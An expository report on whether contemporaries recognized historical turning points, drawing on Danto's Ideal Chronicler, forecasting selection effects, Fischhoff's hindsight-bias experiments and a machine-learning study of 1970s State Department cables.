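# Whether people living through historical turning points recognized them

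## What counts as recognizing a turning point

A historical turning point is a change that set a large part of human life on a new course. Standard examples are the start of farming, the spread of printing and the arrival of nuclear weapons. Historians identify these changes long afterwards, so their judgments don't show what people at the time thought was happening. Two common views are that people miss the great changes of their own time and that people always think their own time is special.

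Many anecdotes suggest that people do not recognize turning points while living through them. American Heritage recalled a story by Stephen Vincent Benét whose narrator says that books about the New York of his youth "assume that I knew I was living in an epoch", when he had not known it. According to Time's *History Doesn't Follow the Rules*, some of the days on a list of historic dates from the past eighty years went unnoticed at the time. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes to come.

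The historian David Motadel argued for the second answer in a 2025 Guardian article, *Are we at a turning point in world history?* He wrote that people routinely declare the crises of their own time to be turning points, citing the revolutions of 1848, both world wars, the fall of the Berlin Wall and the attacks of September 11. Political leaders have a motive to do this, since it rallies support and makes them and their era seem more important. This attitude is called chronocentrism, which Fowles defined in 1974 as "the belief that one's own times are paramount".

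Both answers appear in current arguments about artificial intelligence. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warned that comparisons with episodes such as the Manhattan Project console people and lead them to underestimate how new their situation is. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (2026), in *We've Seen This Before… Many Times*, wrote that every generation believes its own crisis is the worst and is usually wrong. He ranked AI and robotics seventh among the technological disruptions in American history, on a scale he devised himself.

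The two answers can both be true, because people can miss most of the changes that matter and still be wrong about most of the turning points they announce. Bloomberg Opinion's *We Are Living in Historic Times. Or Are We?* notes in its subtitle that some events go unnoticed and some are inflated. People who complain about missed turning points ask how many of the changes that mattered were recognized, while people who complain about chronocentrism ask how many of the announced turning points came to anything.

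### Turning points and contemporaries

The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Turning points* (2008), defined a turning point as an event, action or decision that sends a long run of later events in a very different direction. The system moves from one stable pattern to another and cannot easily go back. The sociologist Andrew Abbott put more weight on the stable periods before and after. In a passage from his book *Time Matters*, reproduced in the blog essay *turning points* (2021), he wrote that a turn qualifies because it contrasts with relative straightness on both sides. Nobody can therefore identify a turning point from the past and present alone; if anybody could, Abbott remarked, algorithms for locating turning points would beat the stock market.

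Some scholars also build surprise into the definition. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* requires a critical event to be both causally important and contingent, meaning that it went against well-specified expectations. That definition may suit the study of revolutions, but it would spoil a test of recognition because it excludes any change that people saw coming.

To test the two claims, this report defines a turning point as a change after which a large part of human life follows a lastingly different course, as later historians judge it. It uses "change" rather than "event" because farming took far longer than a lifetime to become established. This wording also answers an objection that Motadel takes from the French historian Fernand Braudel, who thought dramatic events were foam on the surface of much slower movements, because it allows a slow movement to be a turning point. "Lastingly"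 excludes cases like the 1967 inauguration of Nguyen van Thieu as president of South Vietnam, one of Little's examples. Officials announced it as a new era, but it left the old policies in place.

One drawback of leaving the verdict to later historians is that they change their minds. Time says its editors would have left some of the days off its list if they had drawn it up ten years earlier. But the judgment still has to be made at a later date, for the reason Abbott gave and for a related one that the philosopher Arthur Danto worked out in 1965.

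A contemporary is a person who was alive, and in a position to comment, while the change was under way. Being alive at the time does not guarantee that a person had reason to comment. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes an imaginary English day labourer who is born in 1760 and dies in 1820. He has heard of steam engines and spinning frames, but he still digs ditches and hauls loads. He could have commented on the engines, but nothing in his working day would have prompted him to.

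### Noticing, ranking and foreseeing

"Recognizing" a turning point can mean at least three things, and an invented example shows how they differ. A company starts to build a bridge in a river town that has always depended on a ferry, and an innkeeper there keeps a diary.

- She writes that masons are sinking piers below the mill. This is **noticing**: recording that something new is happening.
- She writes that nothing else in her lifetime will matter so much to the town. This is **ranking**: judging the change to be among the most important of the age.
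- She writes that the market will move to the far bank within a generation and the old quarter will empty, and so it turns out. This is **foreseeing**: describing correctly what the change will lead to.

A person can recognize how important an event is and still be wrong about its consequences. Edmund Burke, whom Motadel quotes, wrote in 1790 that the French Revolution was the most astonishing thing that had yet happened in the world. H. G. Wells correctly saw the First World War as similarly important, but he was wrong about its consequence when he called it "the war to end war".

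Much of the disagreement over whether people "saw it coming" is about which of these is meant. Cowen's remark on printing concerns foreseeing medium- and long-term effects, since he allows that people can foresee the short term imperfectly. A hundred early admirers of the printing press would be strong evidence against the looser claim that people do not notice great changes, but refuting Cowen would require one who had correctly described its distant effects.

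### Four outcomes and how to count them

The counts in this example are invented. Suppose that people of some period might have thought 1,000 changes important, and that later historians judge 10 of them to have been turning points. Suppose also that contemporaries announced 20 of the 1,000 as turning points, where announcing a change means at least ranking it.

| | It proved to be a turning point | It did not |
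|---|---|---|
| **Contemporaries announced it** | Hit: 2 | False alarm: 18 |
| **They did not** | Miss: 8 | Correct silence: 972 |

Recall is the share of real turning points that contemporaries recognized, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of announced turning points that proved real, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. It is therefore fair to criticize these people both for missing most real turning points and for mostly announcing ones that weren't real.

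Two more quantities are needed to say what an announcement is worth. The base rate is how common real turning points are among all the changes considered, in this case 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier an announcement is when the turning point is real than when it is not. Contemporaries announced 2 of the 10 real ones (20%) and 18 of the 990 others (about 1.8%), so the ratio is 11. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after an announcement:

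1 to 99, times 11 = 11 to 99, or 1 to 9

Odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%, which matches the precision. These people's announcements are wrong nine times in ten, but each one makes a turning point ten times as probable as it was before. A reply to Motadel on the New Zealand news site Scoop objects that historians are using past exaggerations to avoid facing a real crisis in the present. A poor record of announcements is a reason to start with low odds, but the objection has some force because low odds can still justify a good deal of attention if the stakes are high.

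Recall alone is a poor measure of insight, because people can raise it by announcing more turning points. If the same contemporaries had announced four times as many, including 8 of the 10 real turning points and 72 of the other changes, their recall would have been 80%, but their precision would still have been 10% and their likelihood ratio still 11.

Precision depends heavily on how strictly a turning point is defined. If a looser definition lets 100 of the 1,000 changes qualify and the likelihood ratio stays at 11, precision rises from 10% to 55%, even though people are no more perceptive. According to the R Street essay, nearly everyone born in the West since shortly after 1400 has lived through a period that some historians credibly call a revolution. If every such period counts as a turning point, almost anyone who calls their own times revolutionary is right.

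In real history, there is no agreed way to count the changes in the bottom right corner, those that nobody announced and that came to nothing. Recall and precision don't depend on that number, but the base rate and the likelihood ratio do, so any figure for those two is a rough estimate.

### The selection problem

Books about the great turning points of history include only changes that proved real. If the selection is representative, a reader can use it to calculate recall, the share of real turning points that contemporaries recognized, but not precision, the share of supposed turning points that proved real, because the books leave out false alarms.

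So many people have written letters and pamphlets that a researcher who starts from a known outcome and searches backwards for quotations will nearly always find somebody who saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a small simulation to show why that person may not deserve credit for unusual insight.

They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know in advance and a larger part that was pure noise. One forecaster reported exactly what could be known. Another always reported the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", took the skilled forecaster's number and added 2.5 to it every time, a huge exaggeration on a scale where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The average errors were these:

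| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The forecaster who made extreme predictions did by far the worst across all outcomes, but did best on the extreme outcomes, which are the ones people remember. The forecaster who never expected anything unusual did tolerably well overall but looked hopeless whenever something unusual happened.

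Real forecasters show the same pattern. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to show that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record by a wide margin, as one of the researchers explained in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020). Warwick Business School's *Those Experts Heralded for Beating the Odds Were Just Lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

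Choosing cases by their outcome is an error in studying judgments about the course of history, just as it is in studying economic forecasts, even though the forecasts are numbers that can be checked within months and the historical judgments are much looser. If someone was alone in predicting the importance of printing or atomic energy, it is worth finding out what else that person predicted before crediting them with rare insight.

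Selection also affects what people say in the first place. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), forecasters have reason to exaggerate the risk if they expect people to check their forecasts only after a catastrophe. Forecasters can also be punished for failing to warn. Lerch and colleagues cite the six Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

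Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. Historians would first collect announcements of turning points, including the embarrassing ones, and then find out what became of each. This is laborious, and the material is often missing. The best sources are archives in which somebody judged every item as it came in, as American diplomats did with State Department cables.

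### What counts as evidence

A statement counts as evidence that someone recognized a turning point only if historians can establish its wording and date, so that they can rule out the influence of later knowledge. Memoirs and interviews given decades later do not qualify, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and an old man who says that everyone knew at the time may sincerely believe it. The first farmers left no writing, so the lack of testimony from them does not show that they failed to recognize a turning point.

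It also matters who was speaking. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) observed that optimists in his field like to compare the present boom to the industrial revolution, while average people encounter AI only at the fringes of their lives. He wrote that during a few weeks off for his own wedding, it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. A future historian who read only the industry's newsletters would get a very distorted picture of what people in 2026 believed. Most surviving testimony about older changes comes from people at least as unrepresentative, since they could write and had some reason to.

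Finally, the words have to be about the change in question, and they are evidence only of the level of recognition they express. In 1517 the scholar Erasmus exclaimed about the new world he saw dawning and wished to be young again. As John Lienhard of the University of Houston quotes it, the sentence shows that Erasmus ranked the age he lived in very highly, but it does not mention printing. Lienhard takes it as a sign that Erasmus understood what print meant, but we would need other evidence to show that he had the press in mind.

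## What could and could not be known at the time

It is unfair to blame people for missing a turning point that nobody alive at the time could have recognized. Arthur Danto argued, in a 1962 article and then in his book *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), that even a perfect observer would often have missed what later historians find most important about an event.

### The Ideal Chronicler

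Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including in people's minds, and instantly and accurately writes it all down. But the Chronicler does not know the future.

In May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the Habsburg ruler's governors and their secretary out of a window. Danto's imagined Chronicler would have recorded who pushed whom and what everyone in the room was thinking, but could not have written "The Thirty Years War began today", because that is true only if the fighting went on until 1648. Danto called this a **narrative sentence**, meaning one that refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one. Another of his examples is Isaac Newton's birth, which the Chronicler would have recorded like any other because Newton had not yet done anything to make it notable.

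Danto's argument has five steps:

1. The Chronicler records each event as it happens and adds nothing afterwards.
2. A narrative sentence about an event is true only if some later event also takes place.
3. The Chronicler therefore cannot write narrative sentences.
4. To say why an event mattered in history is to connect it with what came later, and that takes a narrative sentence.
5. So the Chronicle leaves out the historical significance of the events in it, however complete it is as a record of the present.

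The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Danto held that a question about an event's significance "can be answered only in the context of a story", and that the same event has a different significance in different stories.

The Chronicler can still write a good deal about what people are trying to do. Chiel van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), explains the difference with Danto's example of a gardener named Jones. The Chronicler may write "Jones is planting a rose" because it can be true even if no rose ever comes up, but may not yet write "Jones is planting a prize-winning rose" because that depends on a prize awarded later. Plans, hopes and predictions exist in the present, so they also belong in the Chronicle.

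This leaves some room for contemporaries to recognize a turning point. In March 1814, the powers allied against Napoleon met at Chaumont and vowed to maintain their alliance. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, remarked afterwards that the meeting signalled "a great moral change coming in Europe". The historian Glenda Sluga now describes the meeting as part of the invention of the modern international order. Castlereagh could not have described it that way, but he did consider it very important, and the Chronicler could have recorded his remark.

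Some philosophers think Danto's thought experiment shows less than it seems to. Adrian Haddock, in *Danto's Dialectic*, points out that every entry in the Chronicle except the latest is followed by a record of later events. By the end of 1648 it contains both the events in Prague and the peace, and a reader can connect them. Veli Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that Danto confused an event's properties with its relations to other events. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, but a description of him from the year before was not defective for leaving that out. These are reasonable objections to Danto's account of historical knowledge, but they would not have helped anyone in 1618 know how long the war would last.

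### Unsettled outcomes and missing concepts

In *What did Danto show?*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2026) distinguishes two reasons why an event's significance can stay hidden even from someone with full information about the present.

One reason people could not recognize a turning point at the time is that its outcome was not yet settled. In 1618 there was no fact about whether the war that began that year would last thirty years. Biologists face the same difficulty when a population splits in two, because the split counts as the origin of a new species only if the groups diverge over many generations. Northcott takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

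People also fail to recognize what is in front of them when they lack the concept needed to describe it, even if the facts are already settled. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent many hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. Neither noticed the scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines that a glacier had left around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly than the valley did. Similarly, some old astronomical photographs include images of black holes, which the people who took them had no way to describe.

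Danto discussed only one limit on what contemporaries could know, which was that outcomes were still unsettled. Northcott credits the philosopher Louis Mink with adding another in 1968, the lack of concepts that were developed later. Mink wrote that people cannot tell a story that depends on "concepts which we do not yet possess", and he thought this limited contemporaries as severely as their ignorance of the future. He also listed descriptions that depend on later techniques, such as "Richard II died of a coronary embolism". Britain's Industrial Revolution, which got its name late, may be a case of a missing concept.

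People at the time had a better excuse for not knowing how events would turn out than for lacking a concept to explain what they saw. Nobody in 1618 could have worked out how long the war would last by thinking harder. But a person can invent a missing concept, and the evidence for a glacier was already in the valley in 1831.

Northcott accepts Danto's account of narrative sentences but denies that it sets history apart from the sciences, since the same difficulty arises in biology and astronomy. He also denies that it has much practical importance. Gathering more information about the present normally improves people's chances of explaining an event, whereas in Danto's cases it does not help until later. But, he argues, everybody already knows that some explanations have to wait for the outcome and that new concepts may overturn present ones. He adds that people usually develop new concepts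 by continuing their current investigations, so the possibility of better ones is no reason to stop.

Paul Roth draws much larger conclusions from Danto. In *The Pasts* (2012), Roth argues that the list of truths about a moment is never complete, because later events keep adding to it, and that some of those truths could not have been stated at the time. He also argues that what counts as an event always depends partly on how people classify what happened, and concludes that historians do not discover a single fixed past. In *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* (2020), he adds that some historical explanations have to be narratives, because only a narrative sentence can state what they explain.

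Northcott replies that other theories of explanation can handle these cases. The philosopher James Woodward, for example, holds roughly that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. By that test, the events in Prague caused the war, although people could judge this only afterwards. Roth accepts that science resembles history in this respect, but he takes it as a reason to use narrative explanation in science too.

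Northcott's examples strongly suggest that the problem is not unique to history. His claim that it has little practical importance is more doubtful here. The problem may matter little to a historian writing about 1618, who already knows how the war ended, but anyone judging the people of 1618 needs to know which of their failures they could have avoided by paying more attention.

### Certainty and probability

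Danto's argument shows that nobody in 1618 could know that a thirty-year war had begun. It does not rule out making a good estimate of the chances, just as bookmakers set odds before a race.

Van den Akker makes a similar point about Danto's own book. Nobody could truthfully have called it a classic in 1965, because a book becomes a classic only over time. But there was plausibly some evidence in 1965 that it would become one, such as its early reception. The evidence that it did become one is different and includes the new edition of 1985. A prediction can therefore be well founded long before anyone can say it was correct.

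Danto tried to show that knowledge of future history is impossible, and Haddock examines two of his arguments. The first is that statements about the future are not yet true, so nobody can know them. Haddock answers that this rests on a controversial assumption about tense that Danto did not defend. The second is that people who hear a prediction about their own actions can make it false. Haddock thinks this argument works, but only for matters that people can easily control. He concludes that Danto found limits to historical foreknowledge but did not show it to be impossible. Even if both arguments succeeded, they would not apply to a forecaster who gives something a 30% chance, because that forecaster does not claim to know the future.

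The more detail forecasters try to predict, the less accurate they are likely to be. Mink observed that people may predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many will leave, when they will go or where. Similarly, in 1618 a long war was easier to predict than one lasting exactly thirty years.

How much a forecaster can know also depends on when they make the forecast. At Newton's birth, nothing distinguished him from other babies, so the best estimate of his chance of becoming important was the tiny base rate for any child. By 1687, when he published the *Principia*, his fellow scientists had excellent evidence of his importance, although most of his influence still lay ahead. Danto's argument applies at both dates, since nobody could be certain what would follow, but a forecaster could make a far better estimate in 1687.

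Missing concepts are a harder problem, because people cannot put a probability on a statement they cannot formulate. They can still judge that something large and unfamiliar is happening, so a missing concept makes it harder to foresee what will happen than to rank events by importance.

Danto's argument leaves open whether contemporaries can usefully recognize turning points. How well they do so is an empirical question, and researchers have tested Danto's claim on American diplomatic cables.

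### The end of the western empire and the fall of the Bastille

Unlike Danto's Chronicler, who only watches, real people argue about what has just happened, and their arguments can affect what happens next. Historians have traced the meaning of one famous date to writers decades later, and that of another to the participants themselves.

In 476 the general Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus, the young emperor in Italy. Textbooks often give this as the end of the western Roman Empire, but hardly any writing from the time mentions the empire's end. Brian Croke argued in *A.D. 476: The Manufacture of a Turning Point* (1983) that later writers gave the date its importance. A review of his collected essays, *Christian Chronicles and Byzantine History, 5th-6th Centuries*, identifies these writers as recorders in Constantinople, the eastern capital. The chronicler Marcellinus made the clearest statement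 in the early sixth century, when he wrote that the western empire, which had begun with Augustus, perished with Augustulus.

People in Italy had good reason not to see the removal of Romulus Augustulus in 476 as the end of the western emperors. The west had gone without an emperor before, for more than a year in the 460s. Julius Nepos, whom Romulus's father had driven out in 475, was still alive across the Adriatic and still claimed the throne. "Romulus was the last emperor in Italy" is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, since it is true only because nobody later took his place.

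Some people spoke of the end of the Roman Empire as early as the 470s. The evidence comes from Timothy Aelurus and John Rufus, two churchmen who attacked the Council of Chalcedon of 451. An empire in ruins presumably suited their case against the council, so this is weak evidence that they understood events better than others did.

If the deposition of Romulus Augustulus in 476 changed little in itself, the people who said nothing about it were right not to treat it as a turning point. The loss of the western provinces over several decades is a better candidate. To find out whether contemporaries recognized that, historians would have to read what they wrote over the whole period, not only their reactions to the deposition.

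William Sewell made nearly the opposite argument about the Bastille in *Historical Events as Transformations of Structures* (1996). On 14 July 1789 a Parisian crowd stormed this royal fortress, partly to get the gunpowder inside. The deputies of the National Assembly, meeting at Versailles, were alarmed when they first heard the news. After the king ordered his troops away from Paris, the deputies began to describe the violence as a legitimate act of the sovereign people.

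Sewell argues that within about ten days the participants had given the word "revolution" a new meaning. It had previously covered many kinds of sudden change in a state's affairs, and it now meant an uprising in which a people remakes its government. In Northcott's terms, the participants supplied the missing concept themselves.

The limits Danto described applied to the deputies, who could not know that a republic, the Terror and Napoleon would follow. But they judged the importance of the fall of the Bastille correctly, and their judgment added to that importance, because later crowds and politicians could appeal to the event as a precedent for popular action.

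Scholars disagree about whether people experience their lives as stories. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre wrote that "stories are lived before they are told". Mink denied this, arguing that battles are decisive and plans miscarried only in retrospect. Van den Akker agrees with Mink, because nobody can understand an action through consequences that haven't happened yet. Sewell's account is compatible with that view, but it shows that the story people tell about an event in its first days can help cause its consequences.

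A correct judgment about something the speaker could influence is weaker evidence of insight than one about something they could not. The deputies in 1789 were partly predicting the effects of their own speeches. In politics, declaring a new era can help create one, though it isn't enough by itself, as the officials at Nguyen van Thieu's inauguration in 1967 found. It is harder to see how declaring the steam engine important could have made it so.

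Sewell's definition of a historical event also causes a problem for measuring recognition. He requires that contemporaries recognize the event as notable and that it lastingly transform the structures of social life. Contemporaries therefore notice every historical event by definition, because Sewell does not count the ones they overlook.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, which makes known outcomes seem more foreseeable than they were, affects historians and their readers as well as memoir writers. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

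The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in three experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In the first, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited them, and the British commanders had no experience of mountain war.

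Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four read the same passage with a final sentence stating how the war had ended, and each got a different ending, so that three of the four groups had false information. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, in the light of the passage. These are the average answers from one run with 100 students:

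| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British in fact won, but students found whichever ending they had heard more likely than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff got the same result with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for unlikely endings.

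The ending that students believed also affected which facts they thought had mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who had heard no ending.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it an average of 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did, which was not significantly less than the original effect. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

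People who ask what a sensible person in 1618 or 1789 should have expected try to set aside what they know happened next, but they mostly fail.

People make the same error about their own past opinions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for outcomes they believed had happened, and lower for outcomes they believed had not.

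Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in their main tests, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure may come from the same data, since its summary is almost word for word the same.

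Hindsight bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many other settings. But historians can't use the figure of ten percentage points to correct their judgments, because it comes from students who spent half an hour on short passages. Historians who have read about a period for years may be more or less biased than those students.

Hindsight makes people who missed a real turning point look blinder than they were, because the signs now seem obvious. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Hindsight also makes people who announced a turning point that never came look more foolish than they were. In the Gurkha experiment, students who believed that the war had ended in stalemate without a settlement put the chance of a British victory at 25.7%, compared with 33.8% among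 those told nothing. They would have judged anyone who had predicted a British win too harshly.

Hindsight bias can also make people overconfident about their own time. If past turning points all seem to have been predictable, it is natural to expect the next one to be easy to see. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warned that people who see the past as free of surprises could face many in the future.

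Fischhoff also reported that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. *Predicting The Past* (2025), an article in the *American Historical Review*, suggests that where the record has a gap, historians should write down what they believe happened, then check it if new documents turn up or governments declassify old ones. Historians could test claims about recognition the same way. For example, a historian who believes that hardly anyone in a town noticed a change could predict how many letters in an unread collection mention it, then read the letters and count.

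## Measured tests of whether importance is recognized at the time

Measuring how well people recognize importance requires a complete list of events, with a judgment of each one made at the time and another made much later by historians. Nobody has such a list for world history. The closest substitute is an archive of American diplomatic cables, which Risi, Sharma and colleagues used in *Predicting History* (2019) to test Danto's argument that even a perfect observer would miss the significance of events. For science, citation records allow a rougher test.

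### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues studied 1,952,029 State Department cables sent between 1973, when the department began storing them electronically, and 1979, the last year the government had declassified. They treated each cable as one event. Diplomats used cables to report anything important, but also to share travel schedules and arrange embassy social functions, so the archive holds many trivial events for each important one.

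The later judgment of importance came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American foreign policy, which professional historians compile decades after the events. The historians chose 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,133.

Nobody had asked the diplomats to rate their cables at the time, so the researchers inferred those judgments from the labels that senders attached. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and picked out 22 labels that seemed to show how important a cable was. They gave each label a positive or negative weight of up to 10 (the paper's main text says up to 20), and a cable's score was the sum of its weights. "Eyes only" instructions, a "secret" classification and the label "Cherokee", which meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the cable, all raised the score. Tags for administrative or routine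 business lowered it. The researchers counted cables that scored above a chosen threshold as ones that officials had thought important.

The researchers then built a computer model to stand in for Danto's Ideal Chronicler. It used each cable's full text and metadata. A program sorted the vocabulary into 500 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together, and recorded how much of each topic a cable contained. The model was a gradient-boosted decision tree, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978, each labeled by whether the historians had chosen it. They then kept the model's settings unchanged and used it to predict the historians' choices for 1979.

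This model resembles Danto's Ideal Chronicler but differs in two ways. Its only information about the world came from the cables, which is far less than Danto imagined his Chronicler having. It was also trained on choices that historians made decades later, so nobody could have trained it in 1979.

### The results for 1979

The test year had 321,654 cables, of which the historians chose 168. These are the results for the officials' score:

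| Officials' score | Historians chose the cable | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated important** | Hit: 17 | False alarm: 753 |
| **Not rated important** | Miss: 151 | Correct silence: 320,733 |

And these are the results for the model:

| Model | Historians chose the cable | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated important** | Hit: 27 | False alarm: 173 |
| **Not rated important** | Miss: 141 | Correct silence: 321,313 |

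The following percentages and ratios are calculated here from the two tables:

| | Officials' score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of announcements that proved right) | 17 of 770, or 2% | 27 of 200, or 14% |
| Recall (share of chosen cables that were found) | 17 of 168, or 10% | 27 of 168, or 16% |
| Share of unchosen cables rated important | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 43 | about 300 |

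Diplomats missed nine out of ten of the cables that historians later chose, and historians passed over 98% of the cables the diplomats rated important. Both popular complaints from the start of this report, that people miss what matters and exaggerate what doesn't, apply to these diplomats. But a chosen cable was about 43 times more likely than an unchosen one to have been rated important, so the diplomats did much better than chance.

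The officials' ratio rests on only 17 hits, so chance alone could put its true value anywhere between about 27 and 68. Risi and colleagues also set each threshold wherever it gave the best result on the test data, which makes both predictors look slightly better than they are.

The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. A perfect predictor scores 1. The model scored 0.14, four times the officials' score. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) gives the officials' score as 0.05, but that figure covers all seven years. For 1979 alone, it works out to about 0.04.

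The officials and the model found mostly different cables because they had different information. Only 3 of the officials' 17 hits were also among the model's 27, so together they found 41 of the 168. Nearly all of the officials' 25 highest-ranked false alarms were secret, and many had the most urgent labels. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, and the model correctly rejected both. The model gave more weight to a cable's subject, favouring political negotiations and military strategy. Its highest-ranked hit concerned ministerial talks on Namibia's independence. It also ranked a cable entitled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although that cable had gone out to many readers with no mark of urgency.

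The model's true precision may be much higher than 14%, because an important negotiation produces many cables and the historians had room for only a few. The researchers read all 200 cables the model had rated important and judged that 83 of its 173 false alarms were on the same subjects as its hits. If those 83 count as correct, precision rises to 55%. But this was the researchers' own judgment after the fact, and precision hardly changed when they compared the cables' texts automatically, even as they allowed looser matches. They did not report a similar check of all 753 of the officials' false alarms, so the officials' precision may be understated too.

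### Why most announcements were wrong

A likelihood ratio of 43 is a strong signal, but it still produced 44 false alarms for every hit, because the historians chose so few cables. In 1979 there were about 1,914 unchosen cables for each chosen one. The odds for a cable with a high score were therefore:

1 to 1,914, times 43 = 43 to 1,914, or about 1 to 44

For a cable that the model rated important, the same sum gives odds of about 1 to 6.

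Scientific American reported that, across all seven years, the highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to enter the official record than the lowest-scoring ones. That difference is more than forty times the average cable's chance, which was 0.09%.

Risi and colleagues showed the effect of rarity by testing the officials' score on samples from all seven years, each containing all 1,723 chosen cables and a different number of unchosen ones. The F1 score was 0.86 with equal numbers of each, 0.33 with 50 unchosen cables for each chosen one, 0.24 with 100, and 0.05 with the whole archive.

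The officials' judgments were the same throughout, so the fall has nothing to do with how perceptive they were. A simple calculation from the 1979 results shows what happens. Suppose the threshold stays fixed, so that officials always find 17 of the 168 chosen cables and wrongly rate 0.23% of the others as important:

| Unchosen cables for each chosen one | Hits | Expected false alarms | Precision |
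|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 50 | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 17 | 39 | 30% |
| 1,914 (all of 1979) | 17 | 753 | 2% |

The likelihood ratio is 43 in every row. Adding unimportant cables adds false alarms but no hits.

The researchers concluded that Danto was "substantively correct". They argued that an actual chronicler's task must be even harder, because real history contains vastly more events than their archive. They also accepted that their results contradict any claim that future significance is entirely unpredictable. This second conclusion seems better supported than their endorsement of Danto, because his argument concerned certainty and the study tested guesses. The guesses were informative, though most individual announcements were wrong.

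A signal like this can help narrow an archivist's search. Scientific American reported that when the researchers adjusted the model to find as many of the chosen cables as possible, it eliminated 96% of the archive and kept 80% of the cables that historians had chosen. At least 98% of the remaining cables would still be ones the historians had not chosen.

### The cable on hiring gay people

Among the cables that historians chose, the model gave its second-lowest score to one that was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. Robert Ryan, a personnel official in the 1950s, traced that policy to a case in which Secretary of State George Marshall ordered a man fired, according to an interview in ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), a collection of diplomats' recollections.

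The cable was unclassified and its labels marked it as administrative. No other chosen cable from 1973 to 1979 was like it, so the model had no earlier example to learn from, and the word "homosexuality" did not rank high in any of the 500 topics. Risi and colleagues write that scholars can now see the message as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. (Their link leads to the official volumes for 1969 to 1976, so it is probably not one of the 141 misses in the 1979 test, but it shows how such misses happen.)

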